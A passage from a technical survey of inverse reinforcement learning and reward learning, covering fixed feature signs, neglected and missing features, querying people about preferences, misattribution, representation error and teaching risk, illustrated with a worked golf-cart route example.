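The tolerance ε has to cover errors in the policies and their totals, and any part of the true reward that the features cannot express. Unlike the guarantee for Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, this one allows the learner to do much better than the demonstrator.

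The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, compared with k ln k for the projection algorithm. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and exact calculations, the bound is about 6,500 rounds for 5 features and 15,800 for 50, an increase by a factor of 2.4, while k ln k increases by a factor of 24. The saving in computing time is smaller, because the algorithm still computes a total for each feature in every round. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed's 2010 thesis, going from 64 to 576 features on a 24-by-24 grid raised the running time from 14 to 130 seconds.

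### Beating the demonstrator in a driving simulator

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection algorithm in a simulator modelled on Abbeel and Ng's, with a three-lane highway and random traffic. They used three features. The first was 1/2 when the car touched no other car and 0 otherwise, the second was 1/2 on the road and 0 off it, and the third was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three available speeds. The "fast" demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The "bad" demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and left the road on purpose.

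| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

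The projection algorithm copied both demonstrators, including their faults. The new algorithm matched the fast demonstrator's speed and more than halved the collisions. It did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, because the true reward might depend on speed alone, in which case a slower car would do worse than the demonstrator.

For the last row, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, so the learner maximises its smallest feature total without any recordings. The result matches what the algorithm learned from the bad demonstrator. That demonstrator's recordings apparently contributed nothing, and the good driving came from the signs fixed in advance.

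The worst case alone does not explain the medium speed, because slow and medium driving without accidents have the same smallest total. Driving slowly earns 1/2 per step on the speed feature, as much as a clean record earns on each of the other two. Syed's thesis partly explains results of this kind. Under certain conditions, the algorithm finds a "lexicographic" optimum, which first makes the smallest lead as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

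The thesis also tests demonstrators who are expert on one feature and mediocre on the other two. Averaged over 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors, the fast specialist's policy earned 8.25 and the learner's earned 9.83. A linear-programming method with the same guarantee earned 8.84, although it ran much faster in the grid experiments. But the random weights were all non-negative, so the signs fixed in advance were always correct.

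The units of the features also matter in this game. Measuring the cart's grass in metres multiplies every lead on grass by ten, so the smallest lead is more likely to be the one on time. When the demonstrator alternates between A and C, the learner then mixes B with the faster route C instead of with A, taking C on one trip in eight. Syed shows that a lexicographic optimum stays the same under some changes of scale but not all.

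### When a sign is wrong

The guarantee assumes that the signs are correct. Suppose the cart's demonstrator likes grass because it is quieter, so that each minute is worth −1 and every ten metres of grass is worth +1. Route B takes 6 minutes and crosses 20 metres of grass, while route E takes 7 minutes and crosses 40 metres. The demonstrator chooses E, which is worth −3, over B, which is worth −4. If the designer has declared grass bad, B is ahead on both features in the learner's game. The learner switches to B, which is an improvement under the declared signs but is actually worth 1 less per trip. Plain feature matching would have stayed with E.

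Such a conflict is detectable, because zero penalties are the only non-negative ones that make E at least as good as B. But a careless demonstrator who really dislikes grass would produce the same result. The learner cannot distinguish a preference the designer failed to anticipate from a mistake, and the constraint always enforces the direction the designer chose. This is reassuring when the demonstrator rams other cars, but harmful when the demonstrator knows something about grass that the designer does not.

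Syed and Schapire handle a feature of uncertain direction by listing both the feature and its negative. A positive weight on the negative copy acts as a negative weight on the original. If all k features are listed this way, along with one feature that is always zero so that the other weights can sum to less than 1, their method can represent every reward that Abbeel and Ng allow.

Adding a negative copy of each feature also brings back plain imitation. If the learner's total for a feature were above the demonstrator's, its total for the negative copy would be below, and the opponent could make the result negative by putting all the weight on that copy. The game value is never negative, so the optimal policy must match the demonstrator exactly on that feature. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, reach the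 same conclusion from a formula. If each weight may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of feature totals, so any difference from the demonstrator's totals counts as a loss.

Syed recommends negating only the features whose direction is in doubt. If the demonstrator alternates between A and C, a learner that is unsure only about grass has to match the average of 25 metres, but it could still cut the average time from 7 minutes to 5.67 by taking B on five trips in six and C on the sixth. The guarantee does not cover this saving, because the pair of grass features holds the game value at zero, which the coin toss also achieves. A lexicographic optimum would include the saving, but Syed's proof that the algorithm converges to such an optimum requires all the leads to differ, and a feature and its negative both end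 up with a lead of zero.

### Features whose direction changes

Some features are good up to a point and bad beyond it. Syed and Schapire could treat speed as always good because their car had only three speeds. On a real road, faster is better only up to a limit. At 10 metres, leaving more room to the car ahead is safer, but at 100 metres it may just mean that the driver is holding up traffic. If the designer declares that more distance is always better, falling back from 40 metres to 100 counts as an improvement.

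The designer can solve this by splitting the feature into two, the shortfall below 20 metres and the excess above 60 metres, both of which are bad. A gap of 10 metres then scores (10, 0), a gap of 40 scores (0, 0) and a gap of 100 scores (0, 40). The split also distinguishes a driver who always keeps 20 metres from one who alternates between 10 and 30, because their average shortfalls are 0 and 5. The designer has to choose the two thresholds, but their exact values matter less when the neutral zone between them is wide.

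Samavi and colleagues' feature −(v − v_d)² also has a known direction, because speeds closer to the preferred speed v_d are better. If the designer lists v and v² as separate features, a positive weight on v and a negative weight on v² guarantee a single best speed above zero.

When a feature is divided into separate bins, the designer can constrain the order of the weights instead of fixing their signs. For example, the weight for a gap of four car lengths must lie between the weights for three and five. This limits the weight to a range even for a bin that never occurs in the recordings.

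A feature's direction can also depend on what else is on the list. Take a cart list that contains total minutes and minutes on pavement, with ten metres of grass taking half a minute. The original reward, −1 per minute and −1 per ten metres of grass, becomes

−3 × total minutes + 2 × minutes on pavement.

The second weight is positive because, for a given total time, more time on pavement means less on grass. A designer who considers time on pavement by itself would probably give it a negative weight, as they would any other time. C would then be better than B on both features, and the learner would conclude that the demonstrator is making a mistake. The designer has to ask whether more of a feature is good when every other listed feature stays the same.

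### Known signs in recent reward models

Non-negative weights are common in current work. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, fit a weighted sum to people's preferences between made-up trajectories, and their search starts with weights between 0 and 1. This assumes that larger feature values are always better, so the designer must first reverse several of the paper's example features, such as trip duration and cost. If negative weights are needed, they advise starting with weights between −1 and 1. With n features, that region is 2ⁿ times as large, so if each answer halves the remaining region, knowing the signs in advance saves about n questions.

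Designers have less need to assume the sign of a feature's weight when preferences are easy to collect. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses features written by language models and lets their weights take either sign. It collects preferences between imagined trajectories that differ in at most two features. When only one feature differs, one clear preference is enough to determine its direction.

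Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, rule out negative weights for a mathematical reason. Their costs are weighted sums of convex (bowl-shaped) functions plus a quadratic cost on control effort. As long as no weight is negative, the total cost is also convex and each weight vector leads to exactly one best behaviour. A negative weight would turn one of the functions upside down, and the total cost might no longer be convex. A designer who uses such a method for its convenience also assumes that people dislike, or are indifferent to, higher values of every feature.

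The closest successor to Syed and Schapire's approach is by Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They train a policy to beat each demonstration, and not just the average, on every cost feature. For each feature they compute

max(0, α × (learner's cost − demonstrated cost) + 1),

which is zero only if the learner is better by a margin of at least 1/α. When the sum over all features reaches zero, the learner's trajectory is acceptable to the demonstrator under any weighted sum of monotone transformations of the features, provided the weights are positive. The guarantee therefore also covers someone whose dislike of grass rises steeply after 30 metres. It is often out of reach, however. If the recordings include both A and C, a route that beats both would need less than 4 minutes and less than no grass. Training can then only make the shortfall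 small. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023), which applies the same measure to classifiers, notes that it shares Syed and Schapire's assumption of known signs.

Designers of rewards for language models now also write feature lists, called rubrics. A rubric lists requirements for a good answer, a judge model marks each one as met or not, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes monotonicity an explicit design principle, meaning that better performance on the rubric must receive a higher reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026) rewords each pitfall as something the answer should avoid, so that a mark of 1 (met) is always good.

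Fixing the correct sign for a feature does not help if the feature is measured wrongly. Even if it is always better to meet more requirements, higher marks from an unreliable judge do not always mean that more requirements were met. *MetaRubric* (2026), which uses non-negative weights, tests for unreliable judging by removing the evidence a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

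Junca and Leiva propose a softer alternative to fixed signs. The designer guesses the whole cost function, and the learner is penalised for moving away from that guess, so strong enough evidence can override it. They test this on a shop that orders stock, with true values of 3 for ordering a unit, 0.5 for holding it and 15 for selling it. The demonstrator acts as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, so it keeps too little stock. Starting from a guess of 4, 2 and 14 for ordering, holding and selling, the method arrives at 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1, and the resulting policy is optimal except at the five highest stock levels. But the estimated holding cost is further from the truth than the guess was, because the demonstrator's mistake pulled it upwards. How strongly to penalise departures from the guess is an open question, and a designer who is certain only of a feature's direction may find it harder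 to supply a whole cost function than a sign.

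## Asking people about features already on the list

A rank check can show that a feature varies enough for a learner to infer its weight, but not whether the demonstrator was paying attention to that feature. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table may concentrate so hard on keeping the cup upright that the arm passes a laptop at many different distances. This person may not care about the laptop, or may care a great deal but have been too busy with the cup. In the second case, distance to the laptop is an underspecified feature, meaning that it is on the list but the demonstrations reveal little about its weight.

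In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues express the difference by giving each feature its own confidence parameter. The noisily rational model becomes

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + … + βₖwₖφₖ),

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory and βᵢ measures how consistently the person attends to it. As with a single β, only the products βᵢwᵢ affect behaviour. But now the size of every weight is open separately, so demonstrations alone no longer show how a person trades one feature against another.

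Suppose the cart's demonstrator has the usual penalties of 1 and 1 but forgets about grass, so that β is 1 for minutes and 0 for grass. The model then predicts route C on 88% of trips and B on 12%. It predicts the same for an attentive demonstrator who doesn't mind grass. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is fully attentive therefore sets the grass penalty to zero. It would then choose a 5-minute route across 60 metres of lawn over a 9-minute paved route, although the true total penalty is 11 for the lawn route and 9 for the paved one.

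### Finding the neglected features

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations, assuming that people keep a feature steady when they attend to it. For comparison, they simulate demonstrators for every possible combination of attended features. The simulations give two reference distributions for each feature's variance, one for when the demonstrator attends to the feature and one for when they don't. The robot then picks the set of neglected features that makes the observed variances most probable.

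Before this test, a language model removes features that probably don't matter. Given the task and the feature list, it judges whether ignoring each feature would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome. This stops the robot from asking about an apple on the table and saves computing time, because the number of possible feature sets doubles with every feature. The drawback is that the robot will never ask about the apple, even with an unusual person who does care about it.

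The variance test is less reliable when features are tied together, as they are on the cart's three routes.

| What the demonstrator attends to | Variance of grass |
|---|---|
| Grass only | 0.55 |
| Time only | 0.99 |
| Time and grass | 2.26 |
| Neither | 4.22 |

A person who ignores grass and hurries takes C nearly every time, so grass varies less than it does for someone who weighs it against time. The variance of minutes would help tell the four cases apart, but the method treats the variances as independent given which features the person attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice.

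### Asking for more demonstrations

Once the robot has identified a neglected feature, it says in plain language that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It then fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, using a confidence parameter β that varies by feature and by set of demonstrations. The neglected feature gets a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the original ones, and the other features get the reverse.

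In the cart example, suppose half the trips come from a demonstrator who thinks only of time, and half from the same person after being asked to think only of grass. The first half are mostly C and the second half mostly A. An ordinary maximum entropy fit to the pooled trips gives a minute a reward of +0.82 and ten metres of grass a reward of +0.98, as if the person enjoyed both. With the right confidence parameters, the first half determines the penalty for time and the second half the penalty for grass, and both penalties are 1.

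Merker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with the four coffee-carrying features. A simulated person gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to 5 more on request. When the person had neglected one feature, the method recovered more reward than asking about randomly chosen features, regardless of which feature it was. It also recovered more when the person had neglected two, but the size of the advantage depended on the pair. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the learned behaviour was good from the start, because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too. The simulated person followed requests perfectly and ignored every feature the robot had not named.

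In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand to give demonstrations. Before each request for demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the motion it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person tried all three methods. The neglected features were distance to a person and distance to the laptop. The measure was the true reward of the trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards among the test trajectories.

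| Request | Change in scaled reward |
|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 |
| With an explanation | +0.021 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, and they depend on the confidence parameters. Merker and colleagues used separate parameters only after an explanation, because without one they could not know what people were attending to. Without separate parameters, the explained demonstrations also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When all three conditions used separate parameters, they no longer differed significantly. The request may therefore help mainly by making clear how to interpret the new demonstrations.

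The request changed what people did. They mostly reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often misjudged what it had got wrong. But some understood the request as asking for a safe working distance from the laptop, and others as asking them to move as far away as possible, so the data conflicted. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and only five of the twelve people preferred them.

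This study could not test how well the method separates neglect from indifference. The experimenters told participants beforehand that all four features mattered and reminded them before each condition, so nobody had a reason to be indifferent. The explanation also always named the right feature, which a real variance test would sometimes fail to do. An indifferent person might have trouble answering, because a demonstration focused on the laptop is an odd way to show that the laptop doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

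### How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

A request to focus on one feature asks the person to teach, and people who are teaching behave differently from people who are just doing a task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, modelled the difference. Their teacher imagines an observer who sees a trajectory and works out how probable each reward function is, then favours trajectories that point to the true one:

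P(show trajectory | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | trajectory)^α.

A higher α makes the teacher keener on the most informative trajectories.

Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the cart's demonstrator ignores grass or gives ten metres of it a penalty of 1. Seeing route A would make the observer 98% sure of the penalty, compared with 85% for B and 22% for C. With α = 1, a teacher who wants to convey the penalty takes A on 48% of trips, compared with 9% for someone who is just driving. A is the worst of the three routes but the clearest sign of a dislike of grass. A learner that assumes the teacher is just driving would therefore overestimate the dislike, and a maximum entropy fit would equate ten metres of grass with 2.2 minutes instead of 1.

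Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others cost points. Half just did the task, while the other half knew that someone would watch them and apply the lessons to a new grid. The second group visited a greater variety of safe colours and looped back over tiles they had already crossed 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group. A standard algorithm that did not account for teaching still learned the tile rewards better from the second group's paths than from the first's. The algorithm could only give coloured tiles a zero or negative weight, so it could not treat a detour over safe tiles as a sign that people liked them. Without that constraint, the advantage might have been smaller.

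A learner could try to correct for teaching. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) models observers who assume that the demonstrator chooses actions to inform them. But a robot often can't tell whether a person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that whenever human and robot share the same payoff, the literal interpretation, that the person is just doing the task, is more robust to a wrong assumption. Experiments with human data support this. A designer who is unsure would therefore do better to use the literal interpretation.

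### Asking people to choose

Asking for more demonstrations makes a person repeat the part of the work they already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer. The method starts from the same diagnosis of neglected features and has three steps.

1. Fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the weights to the original demonstrations. Keep it for the features the person attended to, make it flat for the underspecified ones, and centre it tightly on zero for those that a language model judges irrelevant.
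2. Choose the pair of trajectories whose comparison has the highest expected information gain, then update the distribution with the person's answer. Repeat for each question.
3. Tell the person, with each question, which underspecified features to focus on.

Information gain is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. Suppose the cart's learner knows that the penalty for a minute is 1 and considers penalties of 0 and 1 for ten metres of grass equally likely. A choice between A and B yields only 0.03 bits, because the person would probably choose B either way. A choice between the 9-minute paved route and the 5-minute lawn route yields 0.66 bits, because the person would probably choose the lawn if the grass penalty were 0 and the paved route if it were 1. Since the distribution is flat only for underspecified features,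 this rule favours questions about those features.

In simulation, the robot arm carried either coffee past a laptop or a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the method without explanations earned 13.0% more scaled reward than standard preference learning after 5 questions, and 11.3% more after 10. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the neglected features were the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Much of the advantage apparently came from discarding wrong inferences from the demonstrations about neglected features. This step does harm when the diagnosis is wrong, because the learner discards good information and has to recover it through questions.

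Explanations had a drawback in simulation. The simulated people ignored every feature the robot had not named, so their answers did not show how to balance the named feature against the rest. When one feature was underspecified, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined.

The user study again had 12 participants, who answered 10 questions for each of two tasks in the coffee scene. Each person tried the original and the corrected starting distribution, both with and without an explanation. The corrected distribution and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, by about the same amount. Together, they improved it by more than the sum of their separate improvements. Explanations helped real participants over ten questions, perhaps because people kept some of their other preferences in mind.

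Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. They lowered the average workload score from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. They did not significantly improve people's sense that the questions covered what mattered, and participants did not significantly prefer any of the four versions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

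Merker and colleagues also compared these workload scores with those from participants in the earlier study who gave demonstrations after an explanation. Physical demand was 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding the arm, but this difference was not significant. The comparison is also weak because it used two separate groups of 12 people.

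The second study has the same main limits as the first. The experimenters told people the four objectives in advance and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. A simulated demonstrator supplied the original data, so the participants had not neglected anything themselves. The study shows that people can answer well-aimed questions about a reward they have been told to use, which is easier than reporting their own preferences.

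### Asking which feature mattered

A robot can also ask about features directly. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012), Cakmak and Thomaz distinguished these feature queries from requests for labels or demonstrations. According to Georgia Tech, 72% of their participants thought feature queries were the smartest questions.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adds a feature query to each comparison. After choosing between two trajectories, the person says which feature was most responsible for the choice. In the earlier example, the person chose a route that was 2 minutes shorter and had 20 metres less grass, and the designer's units determined the weights. If the person adds that grass was the main reason, a noise-free learner can conclude that avoiding ten metres of grass matters to the person at least as much as saving a minute,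 whatever units the designer uses.

Basu and colleagues tested this with 10 students, who answered 20 questions of each type about a simulated car with seven features. In new traffic situations, they chose the driving learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. However, each richer question collected two answers, so the comparison did not control for the amount of information people gave. In simulations with one set of true weights, allowing "I don't know" answers improved learning. When the algorithm also had to predict who would skip a question, it did much worse, apparently because this interfered with how it chose questions.

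Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also use what people leave out. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, they ask people which features mattered to a choice and treat any unmentioned feature as irrelevant to it. For example, someone might prefer a quick route with two doors to a slow one with one door and mention only time. The learner then adds an invented comparison with the numbers of doors swapped and the preference unchanged. With five unmentioned features, one answer can generate up to 31 such comparisons.

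Peng and colleagues tried this with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, who had to choose mushrooms by a given scoring rule. The method needed fewer examples to learn the rule than learning from plain comparisons did, especially when few features mattered. People did not take significantly longer to describe the important features than to make plain comparisons, but they did take significantly longer to answer a separate question about every feature, which they also found harder.

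A feature that someone doesn't mention may be unimportant to them, or they may have forgotten it. Demonstrations have the same ambiguity, and a person who overlooked the laptop while moving the arm may also overlook it while explaining a choice. Peng and colleagues limit the resulting errors by treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only for the feature values in the question at hand.

### Using instructions to rule features out

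An instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" also implies that other things matter less. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the instruction into a mask, a list of 1s and 0s that marks each measured quantity as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant quantity at a time and penalises any change in the predicted reward. The reward is a neural network, but the effect is easiest to see for a weighted sum of features. Adding noise ε to feature j changes the reward by wⱼε, so the penalty is proportional to |wⱼ|. This pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero, but strong evidence from the demonstrations can override it.

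The softer penalty matters because the language model's masks contain mistakes. When Hwang and colleagues instead deleted every quantity marked irrelevant, the learner did well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's. The penalty worked with both. In a simulated coffee task, a learner that used the instruction without any mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

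Vague instructions make the masks worse. If a person only says "stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person might have been avoiding. Its suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. With the clarified instructions, 71% of the quantities marked relevant were relevant, up from 53% with the vague ones, but the share of relevant quantities that the masks included fell from 91% to 88%. The suggestions are based on the demonstration, so they are least reliable for a feature that the person neglected while demonstrating.

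Language also works less well when the person and the robot perceive the scene differently. In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that such differences harmed teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. For example, a person might say that distance to the laptop matters, meaning the distance from the cup, when the robot measures it from its hand.

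## What happens when the true reward needs a feature that is not listed

Suppose the cart's route B crosses a cycle path three times, and the demonstrator dislikes each crossing as much as an extra minute. The designer did not list crossings, so the learner's features are still only minutes and grass.

| Route | Minutes | Grass (tens of metres) | Crossings (not listed) | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
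| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

The demonstrator now takes C. From the choice of C over B, a learner that assumes optimal behaviour concludes that

4c₁ + 5c₂ ≤ 6c₁ + 2c₂, so c₂ ≤ 2c₁/3.

The true ratio is 1, which the learner has ruled out. The demonstrator avoided B because of the cycle path, but the learner's only features are time and grass, so it attributes the choice to those and gives grass little weight. This is misattribution, in which a listed feature gets the credit or blame for a missing one.

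At a new site with no cycle path, the cart can take a 10-minute paved route or a 5-minute route across 60 metres of grass. A learner that settles on c₂ = c₁/2 predicts a total cost of 10 for the paved route and 8 for the grass route, so it chooses the grass. The true costs are 10 and 11. Any other weights in the feasible set would lead to the same mistake, because they all put c₂ below 5c₁/6, and the grass route then looks better. A designer who checks whether all feasible weight vectors agree would find that they do, and would therefore trust a wrong prediction.

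Recording a noisily rational demonstrator doesn't help. At β = 1, the demonstrator takes A on 24% of trips, B on 9% and C on 67%. A maximum entropy fit reproduces these percentages exactly but gets both signs wrong, assigning a reward of 0.88 to every minute and 1.25 to every ten metres of grass.

These numbers come from a pattern in the three routes:

crossings = 18.75 − 1.875 × minutes − 2.25 × tens of metres of grass.

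Each crossing carries a penalty of 1, so the learner's penalties shift by the two coefficients. The penalty for a minute becomes 1 − 1.875 = −0.875, and for ten metres of grass it becomes 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. *Long Story Short* (2021) describes it as the difference between a variable's coefficient in a "short" regression, which omits another variable, and its coefficient in the "long" regression, which includes it.

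Fixing the signs in advance limits the damage. If neither penalty can be negative, the best fit is 0.19 per minute and zero for grass. These weights are still wrong, and they are so small that the demonstrator looks careless. But the model now predicts B on 34% of trips instead of 9%, which a designer might notice.

### Misattribution in experiments

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), people corrected a robot arm by pushing it while it carried a cup. The robot compares the feature totals of the pushed path with those of its planned path, and shifts its weights in proportion to the difference. If someone pushes the arm away from their body, the push may also move it closer to the table. A robot whose features include height above the table but not distance to the person will then learn to carry the cup lower.

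In a first study, 12 people pushed a robot arm that was not learning. Their pushes changed the robot's listed features by a non-negligible amount even when the feature they meant to correct was not listed. In a second study, 12 participants corrected a robot that was learning. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for one of the corrections, and participants also had to correct any unwanted changes that followed. On these tasks, a robot that learned less from pushes its features explained poorly stayed significantly closer to the desired motion than one that learned from every push. This approach requires the robot to detect when its features explain a push poorly, a problem that *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) studies further.

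Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network does not prevent misattribution. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on simulated preferences between trajectories. In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon.

| Reward used to train the robot | Could the robot observe the food? | Successful feeding |
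|---|---|---|
| Learned | Yes | 97.3% |
| Learned | No | 4.0% |
| True | No | 99.0% |

The last row shows that the robot could feed someone well without observing the food if it had the right reward, so the learned reward caused the failure. Without the food measurements, the network gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and some weight to a joint angle and arm movements unrelated to the true reward. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

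The robot can also fail when it observes everything relevant. In a separate comparison that used over 52,000 preferences, a robot with all the relevant measurements fed the person successfully only 60% of the time. In a task where it had to scratch an itch, it succeeded 1.3% of the time. Performance on that task rose sharply after Tien and colleagues added a hand-made indicator for "scratched", even though the network could in principle have computed it from the other inputs.

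A missing feature can also make good decisions look like mistakes. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. The noisily rational model would put B's advantage at ln 3, or about 1.1, for every patient. Benac and colleagues point out that the analyst must choose between trusting the records and trusting the doctors. They trust the doctors, and estimate the smallest change to each patient's reward that would make the treatments given look optimal.

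### Representation error

How much can a learner lose because of a missing feature? Write the true reward as the closest reward in the feature span plus a remainder:

R(s) = w·φ(s) + r(s).

The representation error ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of r(s), the part of the true reward that the listed features do not capture. Abbeel and Ng say that performance falls by at most an amount proportional to ε, which they call "graceful degradation". Syed and Schapire give this amount as 2ε/(1 − γ).

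The reason is short. Under any policy, the discounted total of the remainder is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), in either direction. So when a learner imitates a demonstrator,

|value of π − value of the demonstrator| ≤ |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| + 2ε/(1 − γ).

Matching feature expectations makes the first term small. The second term covers the worst case, where the remainder always lowers the learner's value and raises the demonstrator's. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1 per step, the second term is 2. If rewards are at most 1 per step, values are at most 10, so the learner could lose a fifth of the maximum. This fraction does not depend on γ, because the second term and the largest possible value both grow as 1/(1 − γ).

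More recordings cannot remove this loss. Under Syed and Schapire's theorem, if the other approximation errors are zero, guaranteeing a loss of at most 3 in this example takes nine times as many recordings as it would with a complete list, and no number of recordings guarantees a loss of 2 or less. Syed and Schapire fix the signs in advance, so a feature with the wrong sign adds to the representation error just as a missing one does.

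If two states have the same listed features but their true rewards differ by d, the learner's reward must be wrong by at least d/2 in one of them, so the representation error ε is at least d/2. For the cart, a minute on ordinary pavement and a minute that includes a crossing have the same listed features, but their true rewards are −1 and −2. The error is therefore at least 0.5, which is large compared with a typical reward of −1.

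Measuring a listed feature badly has much the same effect as leaving one out, because the learner has no access to the measurement error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies people whose preferences follow the true feature values while the learner receives distorted ones. The distortions add up along each trajectory and contribute a separate term to the error in the learned reward.

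In at least one case, listing irrelevant features seems less harmful than leaving out a needed one. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) adds two or five irrelevant product terms to the learner's features, and its method still beats the baseline.

### Two policies that look the same

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a less reassuring example. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right (up to a common scale). Each trip starts in a random cell, and the agent moves one cell left or right at every step. The learner's only feature indicates whether the agent is in the middle cell.

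With γ = 0.9, four policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Discounted visits to the middle cell | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 0.54 | +6.2 |
| Go left, then alternate between cells 1 and 2 | 0.54 | −6.2 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 4.65 | +2.1 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 2 and 3 | 4.65 | −2.1 |

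The first policy is optimal. A learner that observes it and matches its feature expectations perfectly may end up with the second policy, whose true reward is exactly the negative of the first's. The learner also can't distinguish between the last two policies, and both are optimal under a learned reward that favors the middle cell.

The learner's worst match has a value of −6.2 if the demonstrator performs the optimal policy, but −2.1 if the demonstrator performs the third policy. A teacher who knows which feature the learner is missing, but can't control which match it picks, may therefore prefer to demonstrate a suboptimal policy.

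### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues measure the problem by comparing two descriptions of a state. The true reward is w*·φ(s), where φ(s) contains all the features that matter and w* has length 1. The learner sees only Mφ(s), where M is a matrix. In the simplest case M just drops some features, but it may also mix them. A direction v is invisible to the learner if Mv = 0, because feature totals can change in that direction without any effect on what the learner sees. The teaching risk is

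ρ = the largest value of w*·v among invisible directions v of length at most 1.

The risk is also the length of the part of w* that lies in invisible directions. It ranges from 0, when the learner can represent the reward exactly, to 1, when nothing the learner sees is relevant to the reward. The five-cell example has a risk of 1 because the only listed cell has a reward of zero.

For the cart, the true weights on minutes, grass and crossings, scaled to length 1, are (−1, −1, −1)/√3. Only the crossings direction is invisible, so the teaching risk is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

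The risk limits how much a learner can lose by imitation. Let d be the difference between the demonstrator's true feature expectations and the learner's. If the learner has matched everything it can see, then Md = 0, and the definition gives

|w*·d| ≤ ρ × ‖d‖.

With imperfect matching, suppose ‖Md‖ is less than a tolerance δ. Split d into an invisible part v and a part u at right angles to every invisible direction. Since Mv = 0, all of Md comes from u. Let σ be the smallest factor by which M stretches any vector at right angles to the invisible directions. Then u is shorter than δ/σ, and

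|w*·d| ≤ |w*·u| + |w*·v| < δ/σ + ρ × D,

where D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. Better imitation shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second.

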